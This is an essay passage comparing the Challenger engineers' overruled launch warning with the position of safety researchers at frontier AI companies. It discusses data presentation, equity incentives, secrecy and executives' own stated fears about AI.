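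The demand for data was reasonable, and the data existed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights. Heat had damaged the rings on all four launches at 63°F or below, and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers' charts had listed only flights with damage, which hid this pattern. Statisticians later estimated, from information available before the launch, that the chance of a catastrophic failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, blamed the charts. Boisjoly and others replied that the engineers had not had the joint temperatures for all the flights. Whoever is right, the engineers had a sound warning but failed to meet a fair standard because they had only one evening to do it. A safety team that gets two weeks with a new model before its launch could be in much the same position.

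Historians study this teleconference because the shuttle was lost. Managers may also have overruled worried engineers before flights that went well, and those decisions would have drawn little attention. So the case shows how a correct warning can fail, but not how often such warnings are correct.

### Equity, secrecy and worried executives

The people in most of these studies had less money at stake than the staff of a frontier AI company. A restaurant worker who objects to a policy risks a bad evaluation. An employee at OpenAI or Anthropic who asks for a delay may lower the value of shares that her colleagues also own, so they could feel the same threat that Burris found in managers. Money can also make it easier to speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could speak freely, which few of the 40 employees Milliken interviewed could have afforded to do.

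The OpenAI case also involves more secrecy. After Challenger, a commission took testimony in public and published the record, so Boisjoly could eventually show that he had been right. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 can't publish the internal documents that might support them, and OpenAI won't say exactly what the researchers did. Outsiders have to judge mostly by character and motive, roughly as the readers in Barnes's experiments did. A charge such as leaking therefore carries more weight with them than it might with people who could see the evidence.

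The largest difference is that some AI executives say publicly that they are afraid of what they are building. In Burris's terms, whether a remark is a challenge depends on the policy it questions, not on how alarming it is. At Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for slower development, a researcher who says AI might kill everyone is agreeing with her boss. She is challenging him only if she asks him to hold back a model he wants to release. The experiments suggest she would lose standing for that request, not for her forecast. But she can at least quote his own fears back to him, which Thiokol's engineers could not do with NASA.
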